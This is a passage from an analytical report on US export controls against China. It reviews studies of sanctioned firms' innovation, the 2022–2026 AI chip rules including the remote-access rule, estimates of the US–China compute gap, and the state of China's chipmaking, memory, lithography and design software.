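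That last finding deserves caution because it could be wrong in either direction. The United States had listed 1,227 Chinese firms, but only 149 had enough data, including at least three years of reports after listing. A firm that closed within a year of being listed therefore could not enter the sample. On the other hand, a listed firm might move its business to a new company that is not on the list. Albertson and colleagues could not observe such moves, so the firm would look smaller than it was.

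Hayakawa and Yang found no significant fall in total income, which is hard to reconcile with a 58 per cent loss of revenue. This may be partly because they studied only publicly traded firms, for up to a year after the firms were put on the sanctions list. They also treated a company as sanctioned if another company in its business group was on the list, so some of their sanctioned firms may have lost little. Neither study shows conclusively how much a typical firm on the list lost, and both leave such firms' research spending in doubt. A firm that has lost half its revenue can maintain its research for a few years with cash or subsidies, but not indefinitely.

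*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, preliminary work by Liu, Ruan and Zheng of Peking University, covers 46 publicly traded firms on the Entity List, 126 of their Chinese suppliers and 413 Chinese firms that had imported the same goods from the United States. Innovation output rose in all three groups, and state-owned firms led the increase among suppliers and importers. In the days around each Entity List announcement, the suppliers' share prices rose 3.48 per cent more than expected, which suggests that investors thought they would win orders from American competitors.

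In a 2024 *Management Science* article, Han, Jiang and Mei likewise found that sanctioned Chinese firms and firms downstream of them suffered, while upstream firms became more productive and made more original inventions. They also found that as the two countries' technologies grew apart, Chinese firms patented more but earned less profit, as one would expect if they were spending money to reinvent things they could previously buy.

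### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the United States restricted | Firms and period | Main result for the targeted firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Goods | About 10,000 importers, 2000–2013 | Research spending up 49 per cent, patents up 41 per cent |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms | 182 listed firms, compared mainly for listings in 2013–2019 | Patents down 10 per cent, or 14 per cent after adjusting for quality |
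| Hu and colleagues | Firms | Publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 17 per cent, little or no gain in output |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms | Publicly traded firms, 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending |
| Zhang and colleagues | Firms | Publicly traded firms, 2017–2022 | Research spending and patents up |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Firms | 46 publicly traded firms on the list | Innovation output up |
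| Albertson and colleagues | Firms | 149 listed firms, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58 per cent; innovation not measured |

Differences between the two kinds of restriction explain some of the conflict. A firm that lost one imported component in 2007 could still buy everything else it needed abroad, work with American engineers and sell to foreign customers. It had to replace only that component and had most of the means to do so. A firm on the Entity List loses access to a wide range of items at once, and its foreign partners may leave to avoid trouble even where the law lets them stay. Such a firm may want substitutes more, but it has less money and less outside knowledge to develop them.

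The date and severity of the rules also matter. The 2007 rule restricted items that had not previously needed a licence for China, which suggests that they were not the most sensitive technology. Chinese firms could probably learn to make many of them. The listings after 2018 targeted leading firms in fields such as chips and artificial intelligence, where the missing technology was harder to reproduce. The findings also differ partly because the studies followed firms for different lengths of time. Liu and colleagues could follow firms for six years after the rule, and the increase in research grew over that period. Cao and colleagues could follow many of their firms for only two or three years, so they saw collaborations end but perhaps stopped too early to see replacements.

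Studies can get different results just by counting patents differently. Liu and colleagues included utility models, which are Chinese patents for small technical improvements that examiners check much less strictly than invention patents. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents and gave more weight to those that later inventors cited. Chinese local governments have also paid firms to file patents, so a firm seeking state support may file more without inventing more. Liu and colleagues' stricter count of granted patents suggests that such filing does not explain all of the increase after 2007, but it may explain some of the increases in the studies of listed firms.

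Patents can also understate what a firm knows. A company that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to patent abroad, and one that works on military technology may prefer secrecy. Cao and colleagues found a clear fall in listed firms' international patents, but part of that fall may reflect lost markets rather than lost ability.

Subsidies make the cause of an increase harder to identify. If the Chinese government pays a sanctioned firm to do more research, the payment counts towards backfire only if the government would not have made it without the sanctions. Others may also bear the cost, as with the subsidised Russian firms. If a subsidy pays for 10 million yuan of extra research at a sanctioned firm but would otherwise have paid for the same amount at another firm, China as a whole has gained nothing. Studies that compare firms with one another would still show an increase at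 the sanctioned one.

The comparison group causes a related problem, because American controls also affect unlisted firms. An unlisted chip designer that sees a competitor join the list may start looking for Chinese suppliers in case it is next. If listing raised research spending by 20 per cent and fear of listing raised it by 15 per cent among the comparison firms, a difference-in-differences estimate would be only 5 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang suggest this as one possible reason they found no effect. The comparison could also understate the damage to listed firms, since Cao and colleagues found that unlisted firms in the sanctioned fields patented less, and a comparison group might include many of them.

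The most important targets are especially hard to match with similar firms. No unsanctioned Chinese company is much like Huawei, and studies of publicly traded firms leave Huawei out because its shares are not publicly traded. The studies therefore provide more evidence about medium-sized firms than about the few companies that matter most to the dispute.

The results are most consistent for upstream firms. Liu and colleagues found more patents among suppliers of the restricted goods, Cao and colleagues found more in upstream fields, and both Han and colleagues and the Peking University team found gains among upstream firms. These studies are not fully independent, because Cao and colleagues took their measure of upstream and downstream from Han and colleagues. Even so, the pattern appears in tax invoices, company accounts and patent citations, and under both kinds of restriction. It is also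 consistent with the captive-market mechanism. The losses fall on the firms that used the foreign input, and their suppliers' gains need not offset those losses.

### Patents and the ability to make chips

None of these studies measures whether Chinese firms became better at making leading-edge chips. Patents, research budgets and revenue are at best indirect evidence of that. Production depends on the weakest step, so a chipmaker could file 40 per cent more patents on etching and cleaning and still fail to make these chips because it lacked a lithography machine.

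Most of the innovation data also end in 2022 or earlier, so they provide almost no evidence on the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment that began that October. The accounts that Albertson and colleagues used run to 2024, but they don't measure what the firms could make. The October 2022 controls also differ from both kinds of restriction in these studies, because they bar a whole country from buying certain goods, including the machines it would need to make its own.

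Studies of sanctioned firms cannot show whether the controls backfired for China as a whole, because they compare Chinese firms only with one another. If American policy persuaded Beijing to fund research in every industry, sanctioned and unsanctioned firms would both benefit, and the comparison would not detect the shared gain. It would also not detect a shared loss, for example if Chinese engineers everywhere lost contact with American colleagues. Adding more firms to the sample would not solve this problem. Measuring the national effect would require comparing China with a similar country not subject to the controls, and no such country exists.

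## How far have chip controls reduced China's computing power?

The evidence on the AI chip controls comes mostly from estimates of how many chips each country has. By these estimates, the United States has several times as much compute as China. The gap would be much wider if American chips had not kept reaching Chinese developers through rental and smuggling. Despite the gap, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about half a year.

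### Four years of rules

The original controls of 7 October 2022 applied only to chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

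The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed as a test for restricting chips, and the H800 became a controlled chip. The 2023 changes also stopped Chinese AI companies from ordering high-end chips through overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Many of these companies then began renting computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-east Asia.

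In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on things China needs to make its own AI chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) covered more chipmaking equipment and claimed authority over more goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The rule also extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

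The outgoing Biden administration then tried to regulate AI chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

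In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would review licence applications for some chips for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covered Nvidia's H200, which is more capable than the H100 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under licence by November.

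Renting Nvidia chips abroad remained legal throughout. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms did this. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July, and a White House adviser said the company had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

### What the remote-access rule requires

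A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

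Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit of 12 million is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, which The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* rounds to 750. This is well under half the number of chips DeepSeek used in late 2024, and newer models need far more. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export without a licence as a small order.

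BIS adds up the access of all Chinese customers at one site, so an operator that rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another in the same building is over the limit. BIS also combines data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading one customer's work across several sites. A data centre that takes on a Chinese customer after buying its chips needs permission, even if it had no part in importing them. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, suppliers must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping (The National Law Review, 2026).

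The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments each month. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tougher licensing, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

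Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS confirmed on 1 December that the deadline is 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will consider each application separately and has published no criteria for deciding them.

The rule has two obvious gaps. Operators need no licence for computing power used only to rank or suggest products and content, as a shopping site or a video app does. The largest operator in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, so a broad reading of this exception could exempt a lot of computing power. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, which Chinese companies can still rent. ChinaTalk, which points out both gaps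 in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, expects BIS to clarify how the rule treats American data centres.

### The dispute over legal authority

It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to regulate rented computing power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over exports of goods, software and technology. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

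The drafters dealt with this by regulating the chips instead of the rental. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese customers, and a change of customer counts as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, even though they stay in the same rack. An operator that sued could argue that nothing had been transferred. The 90-day deadline is harder to defend, since the operator already owns the chips and may have broken no rule in buying them. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable".

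A court might therefore strike down part of the rule, but operators may obey it anyway. BIS says those who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", and a data-centre company that cannot buy new Nvidia chips will soon lose its other customers. Some suppliers have already gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia distributors reportedly told customers they would not sell to anyone who rented any computing power to Chinese businesses. Many American exporters reacted the same way to the much narrower 2007 rule.

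### How compute kept reaching China

China gets AI compute by making chips, buying foreign ones legally, smuggling them in, and renting them abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated that rented chips supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

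Johor became the centre of the rental trade. By ChinaTalk's count, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026.

Smuggling typically starts with a little-known company that orders far more AI chips than its business seems to need. Servers containing the chips then pass through other countries, or disappear from the site where the buyer said it would install them. Trade statistics show traces of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

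Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and estimates have wide ranges. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China had. The low end is based on indictments and press investigations, which alone point to nearly 300,000.

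Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows why the figures are so uncertain. It bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. It remains disputed whether those 50,000 chips were rented out, smuggled or in storage.

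Estimates of rented compute agree more closely. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 1 million H100-equivalents, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk puts it at about 1.2 million, or about a fifth of China's compute. That implies a total of roughly 6 million, compared with the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million. ChinaTalk's earlier *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's estimate rose partly because China kept adding chips and partly because the method changed.

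Rented chips matter more to frontier AI than their share suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models is rented. Further evidence comes from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found patterns in the weights of openly released Chinese models that he attributes to training on Blackwell chips, which no one may export to China. The models with these patterns came from four developers and include Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, points out that this does not mean the developers used only Nvidia chips, or that they broke the law, since the Blackwells could have been in a data centre abroad.

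### How large the gap is

Published estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from about 6 times to 31 times, mainly because they measure different things. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is, and finds an advantage of about 6 times. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in compute for training AI at 16 times.

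The most useful estimate for judging the controls covers a single year's purchases. The Institute for Progress calculated that if no American AI chips reached China in 2026, legally or otherwise, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, the ratio would be less than 4. If every other American designer could sell comparable chips there too, China would gain slightly more compute than the United States.

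By this calculation, a watertight ban would have made the year's gap at least eight times as wide as it would have been with B30A sales. Some of that difference arises because Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, so sales to China would leave fewer for American buyers. The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies would buy as much as they were allowed to, and China's government has discouraged some purchases. But Chinese demand clearly far exceeds what the controls allow. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that China rents abroad, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

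The controls of 2022 to 2025 kept out many chips that Chinese companies would have bought, but they fell well short of a complete ban. If the Institute for Progress is right, renting and smuggling supplied 46 per cent of China's AI compute, so stopping both overnight would leave China with 54 per cent of what it has.

### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium has estimated how the gap would develop under two American policies. In the looser one, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then narrows. In the stricter one, the government enforces the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. This doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. The gap after that depends on how fast China can expand its own chip production.

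| Growth of Chinese chip production | US-China gap in 2030, looser dealing | US-China gap in 2030, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times |

If the American total is the same in every case, strict enforcement takes away about the same amount of compute whether Chinese production is weak or strong. It cuts China's compute from 20 per cent of the American total to 6 per cent when production is weak, and from 33 per cent to 20 per cent when production is strong, a loss of 13 or 14 percentage points either way. Strict enforcement looks far more powerful when production is weak partly because the results are given as ratios, though the same loss does matter more to a country with little other compute.

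In both rows of the table, Chinese production does not depend on US policy. Critics of the controls dispute this. If strict enforcement turns weak growth into strong growth, the right comparison is between looser controls with weak production and strict enforcement with strong production, and the gap is 5 times in both cases. The United States would then have gained a wider lead in 2027 but lost all of that benefit by 2030, along with its sales.

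How much the 2027 lead matters depends on how AI develops, and people disagree about that. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, and that whoever builds such systems first could gain a decisive advantage. On that view, a 12-fold lead in 2027 matters much more than a 5-fold lead in 2030. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others who favour selling to China expect no such turning point, so they give more weight to the later years and to keeping China dependent on American chips.

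Rhodium thinks neither policy is likely in pure form. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and changes among Trump's advisers to produce something in between, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance regardless. It also thinks both policies require closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental, because the United States cannot bargain with access that Chinese firms already have.

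ChinaTalk estimates how many months the new rule alone delays China's computing power. If Chinese firms reach a given level of compute in June instead of March, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In the model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops puts China's frontier compute a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of all rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. ChinaTalk considers the rule's reach the largest unknown in its model, because it depends on how many licences BIS grants, how BIS interprets the exception for recommendation systems and how many customers hide behind intermediaries.

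### What the gap has done to Chinese models

China's best models score about as well on a range of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August assessment by Rhodium (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates the two sides' AI models "at parity" in competitiveness but rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

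A half-year lag is surprisingly small for such a large gap in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute used to train the best models grows fourfold each year and that nothing else affects their quality. A country with a sixteenth of the compute would then be two years behind. The lag is only half a year, so other factors have made up about a year and a half.

Several things probably contributed. A developer that follows others can copy methods they have shown to work and skip the experiments that failed. Chinese developers have found ways to train with fewer chips. They also have fewer customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their compute for training. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

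Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. OpenAI has accused people associated with Moonshot of distillation. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's design, and China has rejected the American accusations.

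A model that relies heavily on distillation cannot easily overtake the model it learned from, so the controls may have kept Chinese developers behind without widening the gap. CNAS (2025) predicted in July of that year that the capability gap should widen as the controls took hold. Test scores show no clear sign of this so far, but the prediction could still come true, since Chinese developers could use rented Blackwell chips the whole time.

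Test scores also don't measure much of what compute is used for. A developer with few chips can train a good model but be unable to run it for hundreds of millions of people, or to run thousands of copies at once on research. A six-month delay is a small gain if the American worry is that China will have a single model that can find weaknesses in computer systems. If the worry is how widely China can use AI in its economy and armed forces, the gap in total compute is a better guide than the gap in scores.

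### Delays since November

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November. Sources told Reuters that the new American rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. One person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

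The rule can't have caused most of the delay to GLM-5.5 so far, because it took effect on 19 November, when the model was nearly due, and it gives existing data centres until February to get a licence. One of Reuters' sources blamed part of the delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that developers use other models' answers mainly in the later stage of training, when they refine a model for particular tasks, so losing them slows the next update. He said large amounts of compute matter most in the first stage, which builds a model's basic abilities, so losing rented chips should slow the next generation.

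The effect will also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant who has criticised the spread of American controls, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for compute in Europe, where the same limit applies. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is training its next models on its own chips. Companies that build applications on existing models have noticed little effect, because few of them train models.

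These reports are forecasts, and most come from unnamed people at companies that want the rule relaxed. A company that is late also has a reason to blame Washington. Better evidence will come after February 2027, when it will be clear how many licences BIS has granted, and that summer, by which time Moonshot would normally have released two more major models since K3.

### Withholding models instead of chips

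A state or a company can also withhold the finished model. Foreigners briefly lost access to Anthropic models in June 2026, though they kept their chips. Such a cut-off works at once because customers use the model over the internet and have no copy of it. It does nothing to a rival that trains its own models, except stop it from learning from the withheld model's answers. A cut-off that applies to all foreigners affects allies as well as China.

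The American government has meanwhile given up its own attempt to withhold models. The November 2026 rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Companies still guard their weights and block suspected distillation, but each acts alone. As with an embargo that one supplier hasn't joined, a lab blocked by some companies can turn to others. According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as it became harder to get answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

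## Have chip controls sped up China's own chip industry?

Rhodium estimates that the 2030 compute gap under strict enforcement would be 17 times or 5 times, depending only on how fast Chinese chip production grows, and the controls may affect that growth. Since 2022 Chinese companies have taken much of their home market for AI chips and for some chipmaking machines, but they remain far behind in lithography and chip design software. The controls very probably sped up the gains in chipmaking machines, but nobody has measured by how much, and faster growth alone would not mean the controls had backfired.

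### AI chips

The market researcher IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, or 34 per cent, and Huawei 572,000, or 28 per cent, according to Baptista and Pan (2026) in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped another 19 per cent. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent in a year, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, when Huawei shipped a little over 300,000.

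TrendForce, another market research firm, forecasts a bigger shift. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports its estimate that all foreign suppliers will have 21 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34 per cent in 2025. IDC's figure covers chips over half a year, while TrendForce's covers servers over a full year. IDC does not say whether its Nvidia figure includes smuggled chips. Neither firm counts the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so both figures make Chinese users look less dependent on Nvidia than they are.

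Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claims that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. The claim came without sales or revenue figures, and IDC's count for the first half of the year contradicts it, though Huawei may have passed Nvidia since. Huawei's revenue from AI chips has probably grown faster than its shipments. The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components. The increase suggests that Huawei has more orders than it can fill.

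Xu concedes that a single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei makes up for this by wiring hundreds or thousands of chips together into a "super-node" that works as one computer. It has deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes built on its Ascend 910C chip, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). It has also brought forward the first of its next chips, the Ascend 960 series, to early 2027. But by the two companies' own specifications, the chips Huawei is developing each have less computing power than the best Nvidia chips on sale now, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, which relays the Wall Street Journal.

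### Fabrication

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes Huawei's most advanced chips. Its best proven process is what the industry calls 7-nanometre, while TSMC is now on 2-nanometre. Paul Triolo gives the most detailed public account of SMIC's output in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026). Relying largely on conversations with people in the industry, he estimated in February that SMIC's two most advanced plants had enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month. He thought the national total could approach 100,000 a month by the end of 2026, with new lines at Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, and at Huawei's own factories.

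Output also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. About 60 of Huawei's large Ascend chips fit on a wafer. Triolo uses one analyst's assumption that 30 of them work, which would give 3 million AI chips from 100,000 wafers. But Triolo also cites reports that fewer than ten work (a yield of at most 15 per cent), which would give fewer than a million.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Huawei's sales. Even at nine good chips a wafer, the 572,000 chips that IDC counted would have needed only about 64,000 wafers, less than one month's output at SMIC's two plants. Some Ascend products join two chips, which could double the number of wafers, but that would still be under a third of six months' output. Perhaps SMIC gives most of its advanced lines to phone processors and other customers, too little memory is available to finish more AI chips, or SMIC's real capacity is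 well below Triolo's estimate. SMIC may also have moved on to the next generation. A trade publication claimed in December 2025 that SMIC was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips, but by early 2026 nobody had publicly shown one in a Chinese product.

A Chinese company's chip may also come from a foreign factory. Phone maker Xiaomi still has its 3-nanometre processors made by TSMC, and TSMC has made some Huawei designs for a third party. The domestic share of chip sales therefore overstates what Chinese factories can do. The American rule of November 2026, best known for restricting remote access, also tightens Chinese designers' access to foreign factories, according to Rhodium Group. That should reduce the overstatement.

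### High-bandwidth memory

Memory may limit Huawei more than processors do. Triolo judged ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) to be the only mainland company with a well-evidenced path to mass-producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM). He expected its 2026 output to be mostly the older HBM2 and HBM2E, with a little HBM3, while foreign makers sell HBM3E. Huawei has been using up HBM2E it bought from South Korean suppliers before demand surged. CXMT planned to open a plant in Shanghai by late 2026 to stack and package the memory, and to raise about 29.5 billion yuan (4.2 billion dollars) through a share listing, partly to pay for such work.

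He warns that forecasts of Chinese memory output are often too high because they count wafers instead of finished stacks that pass their tests. Losses compound with each layer. For example, if a factory bonded each layer successfully 95 per cent of the time, only about 66 per cent of its eight-layer stacks would work.

### Etching and deposition machines

Chinese toolmakers have gained the most ground in etching machines, which cut the printed pattern into a wafer, and deposition machines, which lay thin films of material on it. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, written in 2026 or shortly before, reports that local firms supply 40 per cent of the Chinese market for both. Across all chipmaking equipment, Chinese firms' share of the home market rose from between 10 and 15 per cent before the controls to 25 per cent in 2024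 and 35 per cent in 2025, passing the government's target of 30 per cent.

CSIS thinks these gains probably come mainly from factories making older chips, where the work is easier. Still, AMEC, one of the two leading Chinese makers of etching machines, had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024, including at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. YMTC, which makes flash memory, has run without American tools since 2022, and its third factory will reportedly use only Chinese tools.

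### Lithography

The Shanghai company SMEE was due to finish China's first lithography machine for 28-nanometre chips in late 2022. The first one reached SMIC in the summer of 2025, about three years late. SMIC has also been testing a machine from another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. Both use deep ultraviolet light, like the ASML machines SMIC already owns. Triolo assumes, for planning purposes, that factories will begin using Chinese machines of this kind in volume in mid-to-late 2027.

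Extreme ultraviolet lithography is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, with former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but no working chips. CSIS says Chinese scientists have "reportedly developed" a machine, which is easy to misread as meaning a finished tool. A usable machine also needs near-perfect mirrors and a way to keep them clean of the molten tin that the light source sprays. The factory needs patterned masks too, and no Chinese company is known to make the leading-edge machines that write them. Reuters did not expect a production machine before 2030. Triolo thinks one could come somewhat sooner, but the scenario he considers most consistent with Huawei's plans does not include one by 2030 either.

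### Software

Chip designers need electronic design software, and Chinese firms working at or near the leading edge still use products from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Chinese alternatives have made what Triolo calls very small inroads, mostly for older chips. The United States briefly stopped sales during the 2025 trade dispute but otherwise lets most Chinese designers buy the software. Companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei's design arm HiSilicon, seem to get it on a secondary market.

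Developers also need software to run AI models on the chips, and most have written it for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. In January 2026, Zhipu and China Telecom claimed to have trained advanced models using only Huawei hardware and software, but both companies are state-backed and seek more state support. Triolo did not expect a general move away from CUDA in 2026. Inc. Russia reports that leading developers, including DeepSeek, still train mainly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly to run finished models.

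### Did the controls cause the gains?

Comparing links in the chip supply chain gives a rough test of whether controls sped up substitution. If they did, Chinese suppliers should have gained most where foreign sellers withdrew and a Chinese firm was already close enough to replace them.

| Link | What foreign suppliers withheld | Chinese suppliers before the cut-off | Gain since |
|---|---|---|---|
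| AI chips | Nvidia's best chips, from 2022 | Several designers, some strong | Large |
| High-bandwidth memory | Foreign memory, from December 2024 | One memory maker within reach of older generations | Early, small volumes |
| Etching and deposition | American machines for advanced factories, from 2022 | Working toolmakers with few customers | Large |
| Lithography | Extreme ultraviolet machines, never sold to China | Years behind | Late first machines, none for the leading edge |
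| Design software | Little, apart from a brief halt in 2025 | Small firms | Very small |

The pattern fits. Design software is the most useful row because Beijing wants self-reliance there too, yet designers who could keep buying the foreign product mostly did. But the comparison covers only five links, which differ in how hard they are to copy as well as in what the United States withheld. Lithography shows that losing a supplier does little by itself to help an industry that starts far behind, as India's rocket engineers also found.

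The case for acceleration depends most on how Chinese chipmakers behaved. A factory loses money whenever an unfamiliar machine spoils wafers, so before 2022 SMIC and its peers had good reason to buy American and Japanese tools instead of local ones. The controls ended this. Triolo writes that AMEC and Naura, the other leading toolmaker, gained production experience at YMTC, CXMT and SMIC sooner than they otherwise would have, and that they have moved from copying foreign machines to improving their own. One industry insider described the change to him as the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". By his estimate, every new Chinese factory will be able to use 50 per cent local tools by 2028, even without government support. This is the captive-market mechanism again, and it is consistent with the studies that found gains among upstream firms.

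Huawei's supplier network is weaker evidence. It includes about 2,000 companies and about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. One of the most prominent is SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by the Shenzhen government, whose machines are tested at a Huawei-linked factory in Shenzhen. Huawei would probably not have built this network if it could still buy what it wanted. But it has recruited many engineers from other Chinese chip companies, which resent it, and these moves do not increase the number of engineers in China. Some of the network's claims also look inflated. An executive at a large equipment maker described SiCarrier's reported order book as "wildly exaggerated".

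### Money that came before the controls

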